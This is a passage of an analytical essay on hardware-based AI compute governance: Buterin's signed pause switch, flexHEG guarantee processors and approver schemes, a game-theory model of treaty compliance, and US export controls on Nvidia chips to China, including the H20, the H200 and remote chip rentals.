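A full pause could also hamper the work it is meant to make time for. Buterin wants people to use the time to strengthen defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation. AI is useful for all three kinds of defence, but defenders would lose the models they run in data centres. Criminals could still use any model that fits on consumer hardware.

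### Who could stop the world's chips

Because the chips need all three signatures to keep running, an attacker trying to defeat a pause would need three secret keys or a way to break the modules. Starting a pause would be easier, since the attacker would only have to prevent a single body from signing. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments.

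Accidents would also matter. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14 per cent

Three bodies each signing once a week would produce 156 signatures a year. If any two of the three signatures were enough each week, the risk would fall to about 1 in 6,400. But two bodies would have to agree before a pause could begin, and a thief with two keys could keep every chip running. The bodies could instead sign a month ahead, which would give engineers time to fix a fault but could delay a real pause by a month.

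A signing body might also be tempted to withhold its signature for political reasons. A pause that treated every chip equally would hurt the United States far more than any other country, so a government that had fallen behind in AI might press a friendly signing body to find a reason for one. Each body would also have to renew its consent every week and could demand something unrelated in return, as American politicians do when the government is about to run out of money.

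Buterin would still prefer shared control to control by one side. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed that the United States win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its hardware. Buterin criticised this proposal in his original essay and thought it better to limit everyone equally.

He has since made a similar argument about companies, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (December 2026). He was responding to a plan in which one supposedly safe laboratory would gain a decisive lead, halt its rivals worldwide and solve alignment in private. He argued that if several laboratories tried this, each would see the others as dangerous, leading to an arms race. Critch had made much the same objection to pivotal acts.

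Another critic, quoted by Coinlive, called the soft pause naive because it would need military enforcement, which the critic thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. The criticism is only partly right, because chips with a working module would stop without military force when no new signatures arrived. But if a country made its own chips without the module, other countries would face the usual choice between sanctions and force.

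### When to use it

Buterin would pause if there were warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI had started doing things that risked catastrophe. He doesn't define those signs, and three institutions could easily disagree about whether a particular incident was one of them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use a threshold of training computation as the trigger, because others can check it. They don't trust tests for dangerous abilities as the trigger, since a test can only find the dangers its designers thought of. However, a large training run isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong, and governments may be reluctant to turn off the world's AI when a developer exceeds the threshold.

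If governments wait for visible harm before using the switch, the first clear warning could come from a model that someone has already copied. The pause could then delay the training of its successor but couldn't stop people from running the copy. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and 32 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each could hold that much. The cards would run such a model slowly, but Buterin's switch deliberately exempts them.

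## Chips that enforce agreed rules on their own use

Buterin's switch would stop a hospital's model along with a dangerous training run because it has no way to distinguish them. A more ambitious design would put a small supervising computer beside each AI chip to distinguish between at least some uses. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call such a device a flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned their work, which develops an idea from the AI researcher David Dalrymple.

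### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The supervising computer, or guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so data and instructions have to pass through it. It can encrypt whatever leaves the chip so that only a chosen recipient can read it, and it can sign statements about what the chip has done.

A sealed case, called the secure enclosure, holds the AI chip and the guarantee processor. Fine wires or other sensors in its walls detect drilling and probing, and the device then erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. This tamper-response system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

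The device is flexible because authorised parties can change its rules with a software update. It can work in two main ways. In verification, owners may use their chips for anything and can prove to others what they did. In enforcement, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks a rule.

An owner could also bind its chips to a rule for, say, six months, with no way to cancel early. Two rivals could take turns binding part of their hardware, so neither had to commit everything first.

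### One training run from start to finish

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the devices could count the computation used to train a model. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 50,000 H100s. If the chips use 16-bit numbers and operate at 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would take about 52 days.

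1. The company declares which chips will work together. Each guarantee processor creates an encryption key and shares it only with chips on the list, so undeclared chips can't read the data. An outside body might also have to approve the list.
2. The company restarts the chips to clear their memory, and every guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
3. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches a log of how much each chip has contributed so far.
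4. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, keeping the highest figure for each chip.
5. At the end, the devices sign a certificate that the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company can show this to a government without revealing the exact figure, the code or the data.

If the company kept training, it would use up the remaining 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. Under enforcement, the guarantee processors would then block the next step. Under verification, training could continue, but the company could no longer get the certificate.

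The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The log stays small, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

A developer could still cheat by disguising the results of another run as training data. To guard against this, the devices would record a hash of all outside data. An auditor could later confirm where the data came from, or the rule could require the data to be at least three months old. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with this delay, a developer who fed each run's results into the next would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

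The guarantee processor also has to check that the AI chip did the calculations it reported, which it could do by repeating a random sample of them. Ideally, the guarantee processor would be about as powerful as one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

None of this catches a developer who trains several smaller models separately, each under the limit, and combines them. Petrie and colleagues expect such a combination to perform worse than one large model, and they suggest setting limits low enough to account for it. A rule also has to concern something a chip can measure, and a chip can't detect whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system means to repair or exploit them.

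FlexHEGs could also encrypt a finished model so that only approved flexHEGs could run it. This would prevent people from running copies on gaming cards, which they could still do under Buterin's switch. Encryption wouldn't restrict models whose weights are already public, and an attacker might need to break only one device to extract a copy.

### From firmware updates to new chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these features.

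| Option | What changes | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Security features in existing processors sign a record of the code and data used | Quickest; a limited version existed in April 2025 | The owner can run other software, so it can verify but not enforce |
| Firmware | The manufacturer reprograms a small processor already on the chip or its circuit board | 2 to 4 years | An attacker can disturb the voltage just as the chip checks a signature |
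| Retrofitted parts | Technicians replace the network card, which links the chip to others, and add an enclosure | 2 to 4 years | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| New chips | Designers build the guarantee processor into the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Does not cover existing chips |

The estimate of 2 to 4 years assumes that the parts fit easily into existing hardware. Redesigning new chips would take 1 to 4 years, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready by 2027, in time for a large wave of data-centre construction. By their own figures, new chips will miss that date. A project started in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

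They recommend starting with the network card, and estimate that a serious development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, a small fraction of the cost of a large data centre. Their estimates for the programme's parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work.

The ongoing burden on owners matters more. Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra 1 or 2 per cent on costs would normally be tolerable, or 5 per cent if regulations required it. For a $30,000 H100, 5 per cent is $1,500. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would also use about 3 per cent of its computing power.

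The technology was still immature in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility. It rated on-chip counting of operations, flexHEG certificates and hardware off-switches "requires R&D", meaning they were plausible but had no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but that is only one part of the system. The lowest rating, "speculative", went to a requirement that several governments sign before a training run could start. Nvidia's existing security features were better suited to checking single chips than to checking runs across thousands of them.

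Chip-making may also spread to more countries while engineers develop the devices, and it would then be harder to make every manufacturer include them.

### A design that both blocs can trust

China is unlikely to accept an American device that can stop its chips, and the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that people have suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. A flaw in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot than one in an encryption standard.

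The quickest solution is for both sides to review an existing commercial design. But companies hurry their chips to market, and few of their customers expect an attack by a state. A new design would take longer, but the two sides could develop it together and justify every choice, which would make it much harder to hide a weakness.

If the two blocs can't work together, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differed. One bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as the blocs didn't collude.

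Duplicate processors, one made by each bloc, are a good defense against secret cheating, because a flaw that one side planted in its processor would be useless without a matching flaw in the other side's. However, either bloc could stop the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor fail. Three processors with a majority vote would avoid this, though the blocs would have to agree on who made the third.

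Both sides would also have inspectors in the factories. Devices would go to randomly chosen laboratories and customers, and testers would examine perhaps one in a thousand very closely. As with random checks on training records, large-scale cheating is the easiest to catch. The chance that the sample includes at least one flawed device is 95 per cent if there are 3,000 flawed devices, 63 per cent if there are 1,000, and only 0.1 per cent if there is one. Sampling therefore works fairly well for a limit on large training runs, because breaking the limit would take thousands of flawed devices, but it gives almost no protection against the theft of a model.

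### What owners reveal, and which chips are exempt

Dalrymple originally hoped that nobody would need to know who owned a chip or where it was, because the chip would enforce its rules by itself. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would need a register of owners and locations, because somebody has to inspect the devices for signs of tampering.

Other protections against covert surveillance remain. The design would be open, so anyone could search it for hidden monitoring. Owners would know exactly what their devices were proving and, under verification, could refuse to prove it, although other governments might respond with sanctions. As with offline licences, the devices wouldn't need an internet connection.

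FlexHEGs could even run a safety test on a model while keeping the test secret from the developer and the model secret from the tester. Researchers have already built a prototype of this using existing security features. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a device that could detect most violations and reveal little else would be close to ideal for arms control, even at a military site.

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt gaming cards and other consumer chips, although the best ones are not far behind data-centre chips for AI work. Large companies already avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons, and anyone who bought a large share of them would be easy to notice. Restricting new cards would achieve little while people still had the old ones. A small tax on consumer chips with very fast networking could further discourage stockpiling.

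This exemption, like Buterin's for consumer devices, would leave criminals with enough computing power to run or modify a small model. Aarne and Petrie would have the police and intelligence agencies handle that problem.

### Who can change the rules

If chips enforce rules on their own use, whoever can change those rules has great power over everyone with an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie propose sharing that power among a few "approvers", mostly major states or blocs, whose public keys manufacturers would build into every device. A new rule would take effect only if all the approvers signed it. Smaller countries could act together as one approver.

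Requiring consensus makes abuse difficult, but it lets the least worried approver decide how strict the rules are. If each approver independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a new safety rule, three approvers would all agree about half the time, and ten would all agree only 11 per cent of the time.

Majority voting would be faster, but a majority could write a rule that slowed only the type of chip one rival used. If a rule needed seven votes out of ten, a state would have to control four votes to be sure of blocking it. The United States and China would probably both insist on a veto.

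Each update would expire after perhaps three months, and the device would then lock until its owner installed the next one. Otherwise, owners could keep the old rules by ignoring the new ones. But, as with Buterin's switch, any approver could then cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips this way.

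Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. But after everyone had agreed on a stricter rule, a group large enough to grant extensions might secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Devices could report which version they were running, but a government could claim that the chips running the old rule had been lost in transit. A better defence may be to keep each approver's key inside a flexHEG that numbers every signature, so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions, though the details need more research.

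If the rules expired, the device could fall back on a baseline ruleset that nobody could revoke. It might allow any work on a small cluster with slow outside links, as well as particular programs that authorities had approved. A hospital could then keep running an approved model during a dispute about training, which Buterin's switch wouldn't allow. But if nobody can revoke the baseline, nobody can force owners to fix a flaw in it. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, since a generous one would permit much of what the rules forbid and a very strict one would protect hardly anyone.

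The most ambitious protection would be rules that limit future rules, such as a permanent ban on requiring chips to report to a government. Someone would have to define "report" precisely enough for a small processor to detect it, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this.

A ratchet, which would let rules become looser but never stricter, is easier to build because owners could ignore any update they disliked. It might be suitable right after a serious AI accident, when governments could ban all large workloads and then allow safe kinds one at a time. However, owners could also ignore security fixes, and governments couldn't tighten the limits as algorithms improved.

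### Balance of power or sovereignty

Even if every country developed AI safely, one might use it to overtake the rest. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that could reassure the others.

A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting far ahead in AI. States could limit training runs or total hardware, share their best models, or let each bloc veto the others' largest runs. Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to a less violent version of mutual assured AI malfunction, because a country that had fallen behind could block a rival's run by withholding its signature instead of attacking a data centre.

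A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading country keep advancing as long as it doesn't threaten other countries' independence. For example, the leading country could promise not to build missile defences good enough to make other countries' nuclear weapons useless. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002.

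The leading country would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee because the guarantee would let it keep most of the benefits of its lead. A weaker country has good reason to refuse. Nobody can predict every technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and checking for unknown ones could mean monitoring a country's whole research system. By the time a new threat appeared, the weaker country might be too far behind to bargain.

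A balance-of-power guarantee is easier to check, but it requires the leading country to give up a great deal, and the simplest version wouldn't secure a balance. Equal limits on each training run would leave the United States with about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and it could use that power to run AIs that do research. A limit on total hardware would narrow the gap, but the two countries would first have to agree on a fair ceiling.

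A veto looks like the most promising compromise because the leader loses nothing until somebody uses it. But a country that was behind would nearly always have a reason to use it.

### When staying in pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game between two blocs to examine whether rivals would keep such an agreement. Each bloc can comply or secretly break the rules, and once the other side detects a violation, both race to build the most powerful AI.

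Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. Let *d* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth *W*(1 − *d*)*w* on average. A bloc does better by staying in if this is less than 1, or

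*w* < 1 / (*W*(1 − *d*))

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, so the limit is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. A bloc should break the agreement only if it thinks its chance of winning is higher than that. Fast detection would keep that chance near 50 per cent because the other side could start racing almost immediately.

If *d* is above 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third in this example, breaking the agreement doesn't pay even for a bloc that is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

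The table shows the highest chance of winning at which it still pays to stay in.

| Value of winning (*W*) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

The result depends heavily on *W*. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, and say that a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might set *W* between 2 and 10. If *W* were 3, a government with only an even chance of winning would break the agreement unless it put the risk of catastrophe above one third. They base the risk partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

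Two other assumptions may make the agreement look more stable than it is. One is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent. The other is that the agreement removes the danger completely. If it left a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the limit would be 70 per cent.

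Persuading a country that is ahead to join is harder than persuading an evenly matched one to stay. If *W* is 1.5, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning would join only if it estimated the risk at more than about 17 per cent, or if the other side offered concessions.

Based on the model, Aarne and Petrie also think verification would probably be more stable than enforcement. If chips only report what they do, each side can drop its own limits as soon as it detects a violation by the other. If the rules are built in, the first side to find a way around them could race ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its chips. But if a verification agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately put all their chips to dangerous uses.

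### How hard the hardware would be to break

A state could study its own devices in private for years. In April 2025, four commercial security devices had the top American certification for resisting physical attack. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown.

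For a limit on training, the effort needed to open each device is crucial. If a team of specialists could open one enclosure a day without setting off the alarm, a hundred teams would need 500 days to free the 50,000 chips in the earlier example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concludes that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a state. It recommends aiming for devices that show signs of tampering instead of devices that nobody can open.

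A software flaw is much worse because an attacker who finds one may be able to use it on every chip at once. The same is true of a weakness that a designer or factory hides in a whole production run. A rival could also use such a weakness for sabotage by making the chips produce small, unpredictable errors, much as Stuxnet covertly damaged Iran's centrifuges.

The enclosures would also have to survive daily use. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the case must let air or liquid through without letting a probe in. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. Technicians would have to either open the enclosures for repairs, which would give cheats an excuse to open them too, or install spare chips and leave the broken ones sealed inside.

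Verification is again easier to start with, because it needs only evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne think seals and cameras like those used in nuclear inspections could be ready in one to three years. Enforcement is harder because the device has to disable the chip before an attacker can take control of it.

### Chips already sold

Like Buterin's switch, devices built into new chips would not affect the millions of chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the older chips using manufacturers' records and recalling some for retrofitting.

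This problem grows the longer the devices take. If the first flexHEGs arrived in three years and the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the capacity without them would by then be about 18 times today's.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the rules need to cover only the most advanced models. They argue that better algorithms will let a small unregistered cluster do more, but will also help the largest data centres, whose owners can use their stronger models to protect everyone else. This argument is reasonable for dangers such as hacking, where a better model can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It is much weaker if AI above a certain level is dangerous however strong the defenders' models are, as Scher and colleagues fear.

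### Could governments abuse the rules?

The IAEA can't switch off a country's reactors remotely. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, countries that import chips will resist giving a few chip-producing states that kind of power over their computers.

Aarne and Petrie propose that national law limit the rules to genuine threats to international security. They point out that verification alone gives governments no new way to stop anyone's work. They also argue that governments will act only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that governments would then impose some kind of control with or without FlexHEGs. FlexHEGs could make that control more private and let several countries share it.

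These are good replies to the fear that one country will dominate the others. They are less reassuring for people whose governments agree with each other, since all the approvers might welcome a rule against models they found politically awkward. The baseline ruleset is the main protection against that, and Aarne and Petrie expect early devices to lack one. Verification carries some risk too, because governments might demand far more proofs than inspections if each proof takes little effort to provide.

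## Export rules that cap chip speed and the links between chips

FlexHEGs are still years away, but since October 2022 the United States has used a much simpler method to limit China's AI hardware. It restricts chips based on a few figures from their specification sheets and lets companies sell slower ones. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. Those chips show what a government gains and misses by limiting one specification and not another.

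### The first rule and the chips that escaped it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It scored at least 4,800 for speed. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory.

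The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, would refuse most applications by default. The rule also covered foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment, so it applied to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations and gets the same score.

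The limits were almost exactly at the level of Nvidia's older A100, which scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes per second. The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a chip legal to export by changing a single figure. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and kept the computing speed that matters for AI. The slowed versions of the A100 and H100 were called the A800 and H800.

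| Chip | Speed score | Links (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 | Restricted since late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Restricted since late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4.0 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
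| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Restricted |

The limit on links was too high to prevent large clusters. In a typical data centre of that time, the fastest links joined the eight chips in one server. Separate network cards connected the servers and carried only about 100 gigabytes per second for each chip, counting both directions, or about a sixth of the limit. The rule therefore barely affected the connections between servers, which let thousands of chips work as one machine.

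DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. V3 consists of many specialised parts spread over different servers. To work around the H800's slower links, DeepSeek's engineers let each word fragment use parts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. The rule therefore slowed DeepSeek somewhat and required a lot of engineering, but didn't stop it from training a leading model.

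### The 2023 revision and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the limit on links between chips. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the bureau now restricted any chip that exceeded a limit on either total processing performance or performance density. Total processing performance is the old speed score under a new name, and performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

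The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density limit stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would score about 4,000, below the speed limit of 4,800. But each would still have the H100's density of about 19, far above the new limit of 5.92. A chip at both limits would cover 811 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that factories can print in one piece.

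The revision also created a lower tier, for which Export Compliance Daily gives the figures:

| Tier | A data-centre chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| Upper | it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| Lower | it scores 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 |

For the lower tier, a seller could notify the bureau, which had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

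Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It did 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100. But the new rule didn't limit links or memory, so the H20 had the same 900-gigabyte links as the H100 and faster memory.

Memory speed matters because a chip has to read a model's weights from memory each time it produces a word fragment. Suppose a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, or 70 gigabytes. For a single user, the most fragments a chip can produce each second is its memory speed divided by 70 gigabytes:

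- H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57
- H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48

The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster at this job, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its speed score.

The H100 does better when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's request. Arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. With long documents, however, the chip also has to keep rereading each user's text from memory, which again favours the H20.

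The limit worked much better on training, because training is mostly arithmetic. Repeating GPT-6 Astra's training run in 100 days would take about 910,000 H20s, compared with 136,000 H100s.

### Which quantity to limit

Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in 2024. That many H20s can do as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, but their combined memory speed equals that of 1.2 million H100s. The arithmetic comparison is more relevant to a government worried about new models, and the memory comparison to one worried about millions of AI agents running at once.

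In December 2024 the American government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two.

A limit on each chip also doesn't limit how many chips someone buys. A company that can afford the extra chips and electricity can make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it can link them together. The volume cap that the United States introduced in 2026 deals with this more directly.

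Any published limit also gives designers a target. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia slowed its best gaming card for China until it scored about 4,700. The bureau's lower tier was a sensible response because it let officials look at chips just below the limit, but Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the lower tier too.

### From the H20 to the H200

The US government reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, when it said it would grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

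In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's speed and much faster memory. The formal rule, issued in January 2026, allows case-by-case licences for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. These limits include the H200 but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the conditions for a licence:

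- The sale must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. (The Senate had voted for a similar priority in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025).)
- Total shipments to China must not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users.
- The seller must identify the chips' users, including anyone who will use them remotely, and must prevent unauthorised resale or access.
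- The chips must pass through a laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, doubt that anyone can enforce the conditions on use once the chips are in China. They cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, enough for about seven simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

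Very few of those chips have arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the list of licensed buyers was nonetheless growing. Slow American paperwork doesn't seem to be the cause. Three people with knowledge of the matter say Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

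Beijing was restricting the imports. Tang and Tran mention reports that it approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and warned companies against buying foreign chips they didn't strictly need.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice, those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each company's 10,000 chips would take nearly four years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run.

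### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

Many members of Congress want stricter and more permanent limits. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in exports of advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". According to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the version senators prepared in July would also ban sales of the most advanced chips, such as Blackwells, for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. H200s could still go to China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

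The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which would affect the Netherlands and Japan most. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), former White House official Chris McGuire said that Congress had softened the act, but that it would still forbid the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China.

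Both acts were in the annual defence bill that House Republicans published on 8 December 2026, and neither was yet law.

A ban on Blackwells becomes less effective as Chinese chips improve, and it expires after 18 months unless Congress renews it. A limit on chipmaking machines slows that improvement, but it needs the cooperation of allied governments, whose companies would lose sales. China's government has denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

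### How much the controls have slowed China

DeepSeek's success, the most commonly cited evidence that the controls failed, is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepSeek's H800s were legal to export until late 2023, so its V3 model mostly shows that the first rule had a gap. The published figures for V3 also imply a fairly small training run, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run used roughly 300 times as much compute, and DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need about 18 years to repeat it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

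China's import policy is better evidence that the controls have had an effect. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports analysts' view that Beijing allowed some H200 imports to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Beijing would have little reason to allow these imports if Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough.

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, although smuggled chips may narrow that gap considerably. Some of the gap would exist without export controls, because American companies have spent far more on data centres. The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Scher and colleagues put it at around six months in 2025. Chinese developers can learn from published research and train on American models' answers, and export rules on chips don't affect either.

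The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its 2023 rule that Chinese suppliers might replace American ones. James describes domestic chips taking over the Chinese market.

Chinese chipmakers' share of the market was growing, but their supply was still limited. The estimated nearly one million H200s were more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Earlier growth also had some foreign help. In 2024, analysts found silicon made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI chips, apparently ordered by another Chinese company.

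### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them. The 2023 revision required a licence to sell restricted chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), this was meant to stop such companies from training models in their own data centres abroad. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips owned by someone else in another country, such as Malaysia. At $2 per chip-hour, renting chips for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $650 million.

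Tang and Tran call renting AI chips remotely the path of least resistance. In early 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to make clear that export controls cover such rentals. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would go further and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

Chip rentals are in one respect easier to control than chip sales, because cloud companies already meter each customer's use and can cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip from China. A rule could exempt small rentals and require checks only on customers who use a great deal of computing.

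A customer could get around the limit by dividing the work among many accounts. If a training run can be split across ten clusters, the limit for each has to be about ten times lower to catch it, which would also cover more ordinary users. Cloud companies would also have to compare payments, timing and behaviour across accounts to find the ones working together. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted thought a well-chosen limit would still affect only very large customers, since most research uses a tiny fraction of the computing that a leading model needs.

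Closing one route also increases demand for the others. Chinese companies have more reason to smuggle chips if they can't rent them, and less reason to rent them if they can buy H200s.

### Are the controls worth it?

The bureau's main argument is that advanced chips help China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations and run surveillance systems. It says it chose "focused controls" over a ban on all trade because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, which makes it hard to tell who will use a chip and for what. One commenter on the rule cited research that Chinese military systems mainly use older chips. The bureau agreed that this was true of some weapons, but said it was not true of the most advanced ones.

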